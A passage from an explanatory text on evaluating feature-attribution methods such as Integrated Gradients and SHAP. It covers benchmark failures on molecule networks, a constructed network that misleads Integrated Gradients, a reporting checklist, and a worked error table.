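Saturation causes the collapse in the middle column. Once aᵢ reaches 1 at any atom, the product is zero and the output stays at 1 even if the evidence gets stronger. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from an all-zero input. This baseline suits these networks unusually well because an atom whose features are all zero behaves as if it were absent.

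Matuszek and colleagues built a network that misleads Integrated Gradients. They took the network for a motif that the method had explained perfectly and added layers that pass signals on only if an atom has an active neighbour. Every bonded atom has one, so the predictions stayed the same. The share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell to 7.6%, although the average score was still 0.97.

A smaller function shows how this works. For features that are 0 or 1, the functions

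x₁x₂ and min(1, x₁x₂(x₂ + x₃))

always have the same output, and x₃ never affects either of them. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives ½, ½ and 0 for the simpler function but ⅓, ½ and ⅙ for the other. Between 0 and 1, x₃ does affect the longer function, and the path passes through those values. The scores correctly divide the change along that path, but someone who deletes x₃ will see no effect.

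The results only partly carry over to ordinary networks. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using *WOMBAT* as a leaderboard because it shows that a failure can happen and why, but not how often trained networks cause it. The conventional layer already changed the order of the methods. Only the saliency map ranked the atoms perfectly for any molecule, and it did so for 3 of 9,999, apparently by accident. Part of the reason was that this network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same as the baseline, so replacing oxygen changes nothing. Tomsett and colleagues similarly found that results on simple generated images with known answers did not indicate how the measures behaved on more complex models and data.

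Knowing which atoms matter is also not enough to predict what a deletion will do. If a molecule contains two copies of a motif, deleting an atom from one of them leaves the output at 1, even though the answer key marks that atom as important. The benchmark also compares only the order of absolute scores, so it cannot detect a wrong sign or size. However, these networks are easy to run, so a researcher could also delete the atoms and measure prediction error.

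### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which includes the size of the approximation error, the random seeds, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that might apply. An explanation of a large change needs a more specific report:

1. State the change. Give the output, the features that change, their new values, and the size of error that would matter to the user.
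2. Report prediction error and ranking separately. Prediction error should be in the units of the output, and the signs deserve a figure of their own.
3. Repeat the test with at least one other plausible replacement, and recompute any attribution that uses the replacement as its baseline.
4. Include references. Random scores show what the test rewards without any information, and exact interventions show what is achievable.
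5. Show the spread over inputs as well as the average, with the share of inputs on which each method does better.

An attribution can find the important features and still get their direction wrong, so signs need a separate check. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests this by directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. For a linear classifier built on those features, importance scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, but the correlation for direction was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 for direction. The importance scores matched the measured effects better when the intervention changed only the last token, where the attributions applied.

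Random scores are the minimum baseline for comparison, and a deliberately bad map can be a tougher one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes such a map, Fake-CAM, which outscores leading methods on existing measures despite being plainly wrong. If an edge detector or a fake map wins, the test measures something other than information about the network. The exact effects of an intervention are the right reference only when the test makes the same kind of change. For example, Attribution A above contains the exact effects of single deletions but still does worst on both tests that use pairs.

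In a large sample, one method can be significantly better than another on average and still do worse on many individual images. For example, if the difference between two methods has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across 10,000 images, the standard error of the mean is 0.002, so the difference is highly significant. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, the better method scores higher on only 54% of the images.

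The earlier function, 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, is small enough for a complete report on one input, where every feature equals 1. Each error below is the root mean square over all deletions of the given size. "Gradient" means each slope times the change in its feature, and Integrated Gradients uses the replacement value as its baseline.

| Test | Replacement | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | References |
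|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, one feature | 0 | 0 | 1.06 | 2.40 if predicting no change |
| Error, two features | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 4.08 if predicting no change |
| Deletion area | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 random, 7 best order |
| Error, one feature | ½ | 0 | 0.27 | 1.20 if predicting no change |
| Error, two features | ½ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.15 if predicting no change |
| Deletion area | ½ | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 random, 14.9 best order |

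The rows for a replacement of 0 show the earlier conflict between prediction error and deletion area. With a replacement of ½, both methods rank the features in the same order, and that order beats a random order. The errors for Integrated Gradients, and the gradient's error for pairs, are a quarter of their size with a replacement of 0, because halving the change divides the error from the product term by four.
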